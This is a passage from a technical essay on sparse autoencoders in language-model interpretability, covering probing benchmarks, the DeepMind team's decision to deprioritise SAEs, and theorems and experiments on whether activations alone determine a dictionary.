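| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with altered test prompts, some of them translated | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation data can't be used to choose a method when labels are noisy or inputs are shifted, because they no longer resemble the test data. In those settings, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

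The result for scarce data is the most surprising of the four, because an SAE's ready-made directions should have helped most against overfitting there. Presumably the logistic regression's penalty on large weights already limited overfitting enough. Smith and colleagues interpret the results a little more favourably for SAEs, allowing that SAE probes may do better when labels are very noisy or perhaps scarce.

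CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, shows where such an advantage could come from. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The latent's direction was learned without the labels, so errors in the labels didn't affect it. Over all sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate.

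Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of the datasets, and the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still read only the last token. When those probes could also combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

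Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A task about the phrase "living room" shows most clearly why the latents generalised badly. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on English sentences, then tested whether they recognised the phrase in French. One latent scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so the SAE had learned something narrower than the concept the probe was meant to detect. They also used a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the scores on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered them, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

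### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues consider four possible explanations for their result, which have different implications for SAEs, and guess that several apply at once.

| Explanation | Would a better SAE help? |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few atoms | No |
| The SAE learned the relevant atoms badly | Yes |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant atoms | Yes |
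| The dictionary represents spurious features just as well as the true signal | No, but better selection would |

Only the complexity of the concept would limit sparse SAE probes in principle. Suppose an SAE had exactly one latent for every concept the model uses. If harmful intent depended on hundreds of these concepts, no probe on 20 latents could capture it, while a dense probe could combine them all in one direction. Smith and colleagues are unsure how far this would be a flaw in SAEs. If good SAEs don't isolate the concepts people need, the method has a basic problem. But harmful intent may be a vague category that depends on who labelled the data, though it would then be odd that dense probes did so well on data from other sources.

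Smith and colleagues take badly learned and missing atoms as signs that SAEs could still be promising once researchers get better at making them. This assumes that these are training faults, caused by the size of the dictionary, the data or the optimisation. If the dictionary that minimises the loss distorts the atoms, more of the same training won't fix it. They themselves write that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

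By contrast, an SAE that represents spurious features is working as intended. Question marks are a real property of text, so a good dictionary should have a latent for them. The people training the probe have to keep it from treating them as evidence of harm. The team had largely done this already by removing such patterns from the data, so spurious features probably explain less of the gap than they otherwise would.

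The reconstruction test narrows the possible explanations a little. A perfect SAE would rebuild every activation exactly, so a dense probe on its reconstructions would lose nothing. The loss of 0.048 must therefore come from the SAE, and the complexity of harmful intent can't fully explain it. The gain from chat data also suggests that the original dictionary was missing something. The "living room" latent looks like a badly learned atom, but the model itself may use a feature that is specific to English.

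### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues found the probing results disheartening, but write that they would not have changed course because of them alone. They also cite negative results from other groups on steering (including AxBench), on removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and on detecting deception. They found few successes with proper baselines, and most were in niche settings. One involved stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. No single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, but if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

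The team concluded that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability soon and may never do so. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

The team deprioritised SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour, and called further research on them valuable. It wanted that research to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It named Matryoshka SAEs, which change the training loss and reduce some known distortions of the latents, as an encouraging example. The team was also open to returning to SAE research if someone made real progress on the main problems.

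Smith and colleagues judged that current SAEs were not worth the investment, which could be true even if a much better dictionary is possible. They did not claim that an unsupervised dictionary can't match supervised search, but they doubted that anyone would fix all the flaws in SAEs, or that a single true set of concepts exists for a dictionary to find.

### Did the experiment test SAEs at all?

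The decision led to an exchange on X between several interpretability researchers. Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire objected that the value of unsupervised learning lies in finding things nobody knew to look for. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the original hope was for SAEs to also represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He thought such a breakdown should have done better on harmful intent.

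Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He expected that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, sparse probes will have little advantage however good the dictionary is. Kantamneni and colleagues list the same possibility among their study's limitations, and Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform dense probes.

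This is a strong objection to judging the dictionary by these results, but it doesn't explain the loss on reconstructions. Nanda also answered that the size of the gap mattered to him. He would have been content if the SAEs had come close to the dense probes, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

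Marks suggested a test he considered fairer, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He had worked on such a method, which removes a classifier's reliance on gender without any data labelled by gender. He thinks interpretability is most useful when no available data isolate the thing to be changed. For example, it may be hard to collect data that separate a model's reports of what it believes from its reports of what people believe, which would leave supervised search with nothing to train on. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if people made a serious effort to collect the data. Marks also acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had worked well on his own example.

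A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the labels express a human idea of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different one. An SAE that found the model's version would do worse on human labels but describe the model better. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. MIB comes closer to that test because it scores interventions by the model's output, and SAE latents trailed there too.

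### How priorities have changed since

In December 2025, Nanda et al. described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible and towards problems with measurable results. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and inventing new ones only after those fail. The team had come to regard its 2024 SAE work as a tactical mistake, because it had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how much an improvement in either mattered. It now considers SAEs good for discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what to look for do better to build a dataset for it.

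In their list of promising research areas, Google DeepMind researchers recommend probes as low-compute monitors for misbehaviour and mention SAEs as one way to generate hypotheses about why a model acted as it did.

Anthropic, which did much to popularise SAEs, has also broadened its methods. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a technique for translating activations directly into text, partly because the output of SAEs still needs so much interpretation. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include an SAE that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

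In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata of Goodfire questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. He argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which he blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, as he believes, then units that match human concepts can arise without labels, and an SAE may only hinder interpretation. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It would fit the MIB finding that raw dimensions beat SAE latents, but only loosely, because residual stream dimensions are not neurons.

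Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into interpretable components. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and recent incidents have created a need to establish why a model misbehaved. These reasons would apply even if a better training objective could eventually close the gap with supervised search.

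## Can a loss that never sees the target variable align a latent with it?

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which flaws of SAEs are fundamental and which are fixable. One general argument implies that at least one flaw is fundamental, because an SAE's loss contains no information about the target variable:

1. The loss depends only on the activations.
2. Different analysts may want different variables from the same activations.
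3. The loss therefore gives all of them the same dictionary.
4. A finite dictionary cannot have a latent aligned with every variable.

It follows that some analysts will look for a variable that no latent is aligned with.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about an older family of methods. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to SAEs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research) argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model computes with. More optimistically, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that models have atoms and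 that larger SAEs recover more of them.

### How close can a dictionary come to an arbitrary direction?

Suppose the target variable corresponds to a direction u in a d-dimensional activation space. The cosine between u and a latent's direction measures their alignment, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the target could be anything, we can treat u as a random direction and ask how close the best of m latents comes to it.

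Take one latent with direction v. The directions whose cosine with v is at least t form a cap on the unit sphere. Joining every point of the cap to the centre gives a cone, and for t up to 0.71 this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²) centred at tv. Comparing the volumes of the two balls shows that the cap covers at most a fraction

(1 − t²)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−dt²/2)

of the sphere. This is the standard spherical-cap bound. A latent that points in the opposite direction from u is just as useful, which doubles the fraction. With m latents, the chance that at least one has an absolute cosine of t or more is therefore at most 2m·e^(−dt²/2). If we set this equal to a small probability p and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − p the best absolute cosine stays below

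√(2 ln(2m/p) / d)

For Gemma-2 2B, d is 2,304. With p = 0.01, the bound is about 0.11 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.14 for one of 16.8 million. Making the dictionary a thousand times larger raises the bound only slightly because m appears inside a logarithm. Even a 50% chance of a latent with cosine 0.5 would require more than 10^124 latents.

This proves that a finite dictionary can't be aligned with every variable. But the proof doesn't depend on how the latents were trained, so it applies equally to a fixed list of directions learned from labels for other variables. DAS avoids the limit because it computes a new direction for each target.

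The bound also gives a rough idea of how large a cosine chance alone can produce. If the directions are spread over all 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between a latent and a direction found by DAS would be unlikely to arise by chance. If they were concentrated in 200 of those dimensions, the bound for 16,384 latents would rise to 0.39.

### Targets made of several atoms

Useful targets are presumably not random directions. But a target can be meaningful and still have no latent of its own, even in a dictionary that has found every atom. Suppose the target direction is the equal sum of n perpendicular atoms:

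u = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / √n

If a target direction is an equally weighted sum of n orthogonal atoms, its cosine with each atom is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two atoms and 0.22 for twenty. Equal weights are the worst case, since with unequal weights the heaviest atom has a cosine above 1/√n. Harmful intent, which Smith and colleagues thought might be a mixture of many concepts, could be such a target.

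The n latents together still contain the target, and a probe can recover it exactly by adding up their strengths. A mask for interchange interventions is less flexible because it swaps each strength separately. With two atoms, DAS can swap the component along f₁ + f₂ alone, while a mask that selects both latents also swaps the difference between their strengths. If the model uses that difference for something else, the mask disturbs that use too.

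Conversely, the target can be a single atom while the learned latent is a mixture. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call such latents molecules. They trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, these meanings had largely separate latents. An equal mixture of n perpendicular atoms again has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them.

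### The theorem on disentanglement

In these examples, latents fail to align with variables because of the number or geometry of the directions. Alignment can also fail because several explanations fit the same data. Squires and Ravikumar give a small example in which an activation takes two values, u and v, equally often. In one explanation, one concept always produces u and another always produces v. In another, a concept present in three quarters of inputs produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a second concept, present in the remaining quarter, always produces v. Both explanations predict u and v half the time each. But when v appears, the concept is certain under the first explanation, while both concepts are equally likely under the second.

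Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general result for disentanglement, which is research on finding the separate factors behind a dataset. In a set of images, these might be an object's shape, colour and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. Most methods were variational autoencoders, which also learn by reconstructing their inputs.

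The theorem assumes that there are at least two factors, that they are statistically independent, and that their values have a probability density. This assumption of independence is called a factorised prior. Under it, there are infinitely many ways to replace the factors z with new factors f(z) that have exactly the same distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. The proof constructs them in four steps:

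1. Replace the value of each factor with its percentile, so that every factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert the percentiles into values from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve).
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every coordinate mixes all the others. Independent standard normal variables look the same from every angle, so their distribution doesn't change.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, to return to the original scale.

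If two factors are already standard normal, only the rotation is needed. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are again independent and standard normal.

For any process that generates data from z, a second process can start from f(z), undo f, and then continue exactly like the first. The two processes produce the same data distribution, even though their factors are completely entangled with each other. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, however much data it has.

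Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. On average, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. This is a separate problem for unsupervised methods, because even if one training run finds the right factors, the analyst may not know which run it was.

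### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues say their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem does show that the method has to make correct assumptions about that structure.

An SAE makes the strong assumptions that activations are sums of directions and that only a few directions are active at once. Both exclude many of the theorem's alternative solutions. The function f is usually non-linear, so a process that has to undo it is no longer a sum of directions. Rotation also reduces sparsity, because if only one factor is active, a rotation that mixes all the coordinates makes every coordinate active.

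The theorem doesn't strictly apply to sparse atoms, because it requires a probability density, and a strength that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one. It also assumes independent factors, but real concepts are rarely independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but didn't prove one.

Squires and Ravikumar show how much such assumptions can achieve. If the factors are independent, the data are a linear function of them, and there are no more factors than dimensions, the remaining ambiguity is a rotation. If at most one factor is normally distributed, that ambiguity disappears, and the factors are determined up to order and, in general, sign and scale. Sparsity can also make the solution unique under certain conditions, even with more atoms than dimensions.

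Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove another impossibility theorem, which shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine which latents are active. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different latents. To address this, the paper proposes changes to the SAE that make its results more consistent between training runs.

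### Do all analysts get the same dictionary?

A standard SAE's loss depends only on the activations, but some newer losses also use the model's outputs or its later layers. These losses still include no information about what an analyst is looking for, only about which directions the model uses. That could be enough to align a latent with the target variable if the target is one of the model's own variables.

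Analysts can also influence the dictionary through their choice of training text. In the theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, an SAE that is too small for all the atoms recovers the ones most common in its training data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text and compared them in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in the other SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. For principal components, an older way of finding directions, the share was at most 15%. Many latents still had no match that close, so analysts who choose different text get partly different dictionaries.

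To find a latent for the position of the correct answer, one could therefore train an SAE on multiple-choice questions without changing the loss. This would make the relevant atoms more common, but it might not separate them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that no method could separate two atoms that always occur together. Position and letter would always occur together if each position always had the same letter. Choosing text in which they vary independently takes some knowledge of the target.

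Analysts want different variables from the same activations, such as the position and the letter of a correct answer, but one dictionary could have latents for both and for thousands of others. Their different aims would rule out a single dictionary only if they might ask for any direction at all. In practice, they mostly want variables that the model computes with, and a model has a limited number of those, though nobody knows how many.

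An analyst can still choose the wrong target variable. Mueller and colleagues note that a language model may use concepts unrelated to those a person would use for the same task. A variable that seems simple to the analyst may then be a complicated mixture for the model, as in the sum of twenty atoms. DAS or a probe can still fit a direction to that variable, but a good dictionary would have no single latent for it.

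### How much information selection adds

The impossibility argument applies only to the dictionary. Analysts who start with the same dictionary don't all end up with the same latents, because they use the target variable to select them.

We can count how much information selection can add. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Choosing a set of 20 takes

log₂(16,384 choose 20) ≈ 219 bits

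A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so identifying an arbitrary set of 20 latents takes at least 219 labels. The roughly 300 training pairs for the multiple-choice task could in principle provide enough information, because each provides up to two bits about which of four positions is correct, for a total of up to about 600 bits.

This selection helps even with a random target. If we extend the earlier bound to every possible set of 20 latents, then with 99% probability the best set spans a subspace whose cosine with the target is at most about 0.40, compared with a limit of 0.11 for a single latent. But a cosine of 0.40 captures only 16% of the target's squared length. By the spherical-cap bound, approximating an arbitrary direction to a cosine of at least 0.71 takes at least 1,150 bits, far more than the choice of 20 latents can provide. Selecting 2,304 independent latents would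 span every direction, but then the swap would replace nearly the whole activation.

If the target is instead an atom with its own latent, 14 bits are enough, and an analyst should need far fewer labels to find it than to learn a direction from scratch. But in the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes had no average advantage when labels were scarce. This suggests that the dictionaries often lacked a good latent for the target, or that ordinary probes needed fewer labels than this counting implies.

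Like Barez and colleagues, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. For example, researchers may want to learn which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. This still requires labels, but only to select among concepts that nobody had to name beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues also expect that better methods may make SAEs more competitive on known concepts.

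### Any variable, or only the model's own?

The random-direction bound alone is enough to prove that no fixed dictionary can guarantee an aligned latent for every target.

An unsupervised dictionary might still match supervised search on the variables a model actually uses, because those variables might shape the activations in a way that lowers the loss of any dictionary that contains them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain why with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a single word for the two together. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient, even if nobody has told the person which of the two they will need to describe.

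Apollo Research's post gives a counterexample in which the most economical dictionary may be the wrong one. Suppose a model represents objects that are red or blue and square or circular. A factored dictionary has four latents, one for each colour and shape, and two are active for every object. A composed dictionary also has four, one for each combination, such as "red square", but only one is active for every object. If each colour and shape has a perpendicular direction of length one, both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. For each object, the strengths of the active latents add up to 2 in the factored dictionary and about 1.41 in the composed one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the composed dictionary, even if the model uses colour and shape separately.

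This affects interchange interventions. Suppose the base is a red square, the counterfactual is a blue circle, and the target variable is colour, so the result should be a blue square. In the factored dictionary, a mask can produce this result by swapping the two colour latents. In the composed dictionary, the latent for "blue square" is inactive on both inputs, so no mask can activate it. DAS can still find the right direction because it doesn't depend on either dictionary. A dictionary could therefore fail on one of the model's own variables even if it minimised its loss perfectly.

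The example works only when there are few combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the composed dictionary would need 10,000 latents and the factored one only 200, so a limit on dictionary size would favour the factored version. The uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also does not cover the example, because it requires every combination of atoms to occur, including red with blue. Whether real activations are varied enough is an empirical question.

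In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the post's defenders agreed that they had no conclusive argument against breaking down activations one at a time, but maintained that an SAE at a single layer can't reveal whether the model uses composed or factored features. One commenter replied that this matters little for understanding a model, since the latents for "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red. That may be enough for tracing how red things affect the output, but it doesn't help with using a mask to produce a blue square.

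*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports tests on artificial data, where the true sparse variables and their compression into activations were known. SAEs trained only on the compressed activations came close to the supervised ceiling, as long as the variables were sparse enough to be recoverable in principle. The score measured how well a linear regression could predict one SAE's latents from another's, which is more lenient than requiring one latent per variable. The data were also built to fit an SAE's assumptions. The result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that training without labels can never come close to a supervised result, but it leaves open whether language models store variables this way.

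## When do the activations alone determine the dictionary?

A dictionary is identifiable if the activations allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as listing the latents in a different order. If the directions a model uses were identifiable, an analyst would not need labels to learn them, only to recognise them afterwards. However, activations determine a dictionary only when combined with assumptions about how the activations arose. Locatello and colleagues proved that assuming independent factors is not enough.

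### Two sources in two dimensions

Suppose two independent sources produce two-dimensional activations, and each source has its own direction, perpendicular to the other's. If both sources follow a standard normal distribution, the activations form a cloud that looks the same from every angle. Turning both directions by 30 degrees would produce an identical cloud, so even infinitely many activations can't determine which pair of directions is right.

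Now suppose each source is zero on 90% of inputs and normally distributed on the other 10%. Both sources are zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is active on 18%, and both are active on 1%. The activations with exactly one active source lie on two straight lines through the origin, one along each source's direction, and these lines are visible in the scatter plot. Rotating the directions by 30 degrees rotates the lines by the same angle.

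Minimising the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss picks out the same lines. When only one source is active, with strength 1, the absolute strengths sum to 1 in the true coordinates. In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, both strengths are 0.71, so they sum to 1.41. Averaged over all inputs, the sum is about 0.16 in the true coordinates and 0.22 in the turned ones. For the two normal sources, the average sum is 1.60 at every angle, so minimising it does not single out any direction.

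An analyst who knew the first source's value on some inputs could fit its direction by regression in either case, even in the round cloud. When the sources are sparse, the analyst can instead find the directions by assuming sparsity, and needs labels only to decide which line belongs to which source.

Assumptions other than sparsity can also work. For example, two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and the directions of its edges identify the axes. But sparsity has the advantage of still working when there are more atoms than dimensions. The three features 120 degrees apart would show up as three rays, as long as they mostly activate one at a time.

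The danger is that a method returns an answer even when its assumption is false. An SAE trained on the round cloud would still produce directions, but they would depend on the SAE's random initialization.

### The classical theorem for sparse dictionaries

Mathematicians worked out when sparsity determines a dictionary well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) write each data point as Az, where the m columns of A are the atoms and z lists their strengths, at most k of which are non-zero. They study when A is the only dictionary of m atoms, up to their order and scale, that can rebuild every data point from at most k atoms.

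Two different lists of strengths, each with at most k non-zero entries, must never produce the same data point. The difference between two such lists has up to 2k non-zero entries, so this condition holds exactly when any 2k atoms are linearly independent. The three directions at 120 degrees meet it for k = 1, but fail it for k = 2 if strengths can be negative, because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃.

For k = 1 the proof is short. Every data point is a multiple of one atom, and the rival dictionary must reconstruct it from a single column, so it needs a column along each atom's line. Two atoms can't share a column, because they would then lie on the same line. Since the rival dictionary has only m columns, it has exactly one for each atom.

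For k = 2, the data points that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in a plane. If there are enough of these points, some pair of columns in the rival dictionary must reconstruct at least two points that lie in different directions, so that pair spans the same plane. This determines the plane but not the atoms within it. To isolate atom 1, the data must also contain points that combine it with another atom, say atom 3. The two planes intersect in the line spanned by atom 1.

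Each atom therefore has to occur with different combinations of other atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, made this precise with the singleton intersection property, which requires each atom to be the only one that belongs to all the groups in which it occurs. Sixteen atoms that occur four at a time could form 1,820 different groups, but eight are enough if we arrange the atoms in a four-by-four grid and let each row and each column be a group. Each atom is then the only one in both its row and its column.

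Garfinkle and Hillar also proved that the result still holds with noise, and that the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. Peng and colleagues have since proved a related theorem that also covers rival dictionaries of other sizes.

These conditions explain Apollo Research's example of red and blue squares and circles, in which the sparsity penalty favoured latents such as "red square". Each colour occurs with both shapes, so the groups are varied enough. But objects with the same colour and shape all had exactly the same activation, so the data consisted of only four points, which four composed latents can rebuild. If the strengths of colour and shape vary separately from object to object, the red squares spread out over part of a plane, and a single "red square" latent covers only one line in it. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem then implies that, given seven examples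 of each combination with different ratios between the two strengths, any four latents that rebuild all the examples, using two for each example, must be the four atoms (red, blue, square and circle).

The guarantee weakens if the dictionary is too large. In this example, each extra latent reduces by one the number of atoms the dictionary must include, so five latents must include at least three of the atoms, and eight need not include any. The eight latents could be two slanted directions in each of the four planes, which also reconstruct every activation using two latents at a time.

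The amount of data is another obstacle. Hillar and Sommer showed that k + 1 randomly drawn samples from each possible group of k atoms are enough to determine the dictionary. For 16,384 atoms with 64 active at once, that comes to more than 10^182 samples, while SAE training typically uses billions. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to SAEs trained on that little data.

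Real activations are also never exactly sparse, so atoms that are almost dependent cause trouble too. The restricted isometry property is a more robust version of the condition on the atoms. It requires that, for every list z with few non-zero strengths,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. Any small group of atoms is then nearly perpendicular, and clearly different lists produce clearly different activations. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a corresponding result for SAEs, under which a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features. Trained SAEs always leave some error.

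### Which assumption does the work?

Squires and Ravikumar offer a general way to determine whether a set of assumptions makes the solution unique. They describe how activations arise using a concept distribution, which specifies how often, how strongly and in what combinations the concepts occur, and a mixing, which turns concepts into activations and may add noise. Two such pairs are feature equivalent if they produce the same distribution of activations, so that no amount of data can distinguish them.

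Suppose some function translates the concepts of one description into those of the other. Squires and Ravikumar ask two separate questions about each possible translation:

1. Does it turn a permitted concept distribution into another permitted one?
2. Can a permitted mixing compensate for it, so that the activations stay the same?

Their intersection theorem applies when all permitted concept distributions assign zero probability to the same events and the mixing loses no information about the concepts, apart from noise of a known form. If only trivial translations, such as reordering, pass both tests, the solution is unique up to those translations.

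In the two-source example, a linear, invertible mixing can compensate for any invertible linear translation, but not for the curved ones in Locatello and colleagues' proof. If the sources must also be independent with variance one, and at most one of them can be normally distributed, the only linear translations left are reordering and changes of sign. The assumptions about the mixing and the sources each exclude translations that the other allows.

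For sparse dictionaries, the second test rules out nearly every translation. If the mixing is linear and any 2k atoms are independent, only reordering and rescaling keep every k-sparse list k-sparse. The concept distribution then only has to cover all k-sparse lists, which means that every group of k atoms must occur. This condition requires more variety than Garfinkle and Hillar's.

Squires and Ravikumar point out that an ordinary SAE does not meet the condition on the mixing, because nothing in its architecture keeps small groups of latents independent. They suggest checking the dictionary after training. They leave open what happens when no permitted description fits the data exactly, which is presumably the usual case for a language model.

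### Do two training runs agree?

If the activations determined a single dictionary and training found it, two SAEs trained on the same data would learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

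Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so a single run can miss features a person would find meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's true features.

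They blame the loss function's many local optima, where training can get stuck. If that is the whole explanation, the activations might still determine the best dictionary, and better optimisation would find it. But runs could also differ because several dictionaries fit about equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). With up to 10 billion tokens of training, the unstable share fell to about 8%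 and levelled off.

The unstable latents matter less to the model than the stable ones. They activate less often and tend to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The agreement among the stable latents seems to reflect something GPT-2 learned, because it collapsed when the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

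Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, placing 80 atoms in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar subspaces. The classical theorem gives no guarantee here, since any three atoms in one plane are linearly dependent. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

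If the target variable lies in such a crowded plane, an analyst might find no latent for it, while DAS could still find its direction. Swapping the whole plane would transfer the target along with everything else stored there.

The choice of SAE also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable with the older ReLU design, which penalizes the sum of latent strengths, and Paulo and Belrose also found that design more consistent. But at similar sparsity, the ReLU design explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Consistency is a poor goal by itself, since a method can achieve it by describing the activations less accurately.

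### One dictionary, different active latents

Two runs can learn the same directions and still encode an activation differently. Nelson and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a dictionary that has four latents in one plane. Two lie along perpendicular axes, and the other two are slanted. Suppose the slanted ones point along (1, ½) and (½, 1), scaled to length one. The activation (3, 3) is then the sum of the two axis latents with strength 3 each, or of the two slanted latents with strength about 2.24 each. Both sums use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so an encoder could use either pair.

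Nelson and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity is well known in sparse coding. Their paper proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. Testing the restricted isometry property would help show how close real SAEs come, but this requires checking every small group of latents, and a dictionary has far too many.

They solve this by testing only the groups that actually occur. Their approximate version of the property takes two random inputs and requires all the latents active on either input to be nearly perpendicular to one another. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it and have low reconstruction error on practically every input, their dictionaries and active latents must nearly match, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also requires varied data. For every atom, two random inputs must sometimes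 share only that atom, and the strengths within each group must vary in all directions. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. The last version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table compares runs with different seeds, first on artificial data with 4,096 known atoms and then on activations from Pythia-160M. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched latents, and "active latents" is the overlap between the sets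 of latents active on the same input. For both, 1 is perfect agreement.

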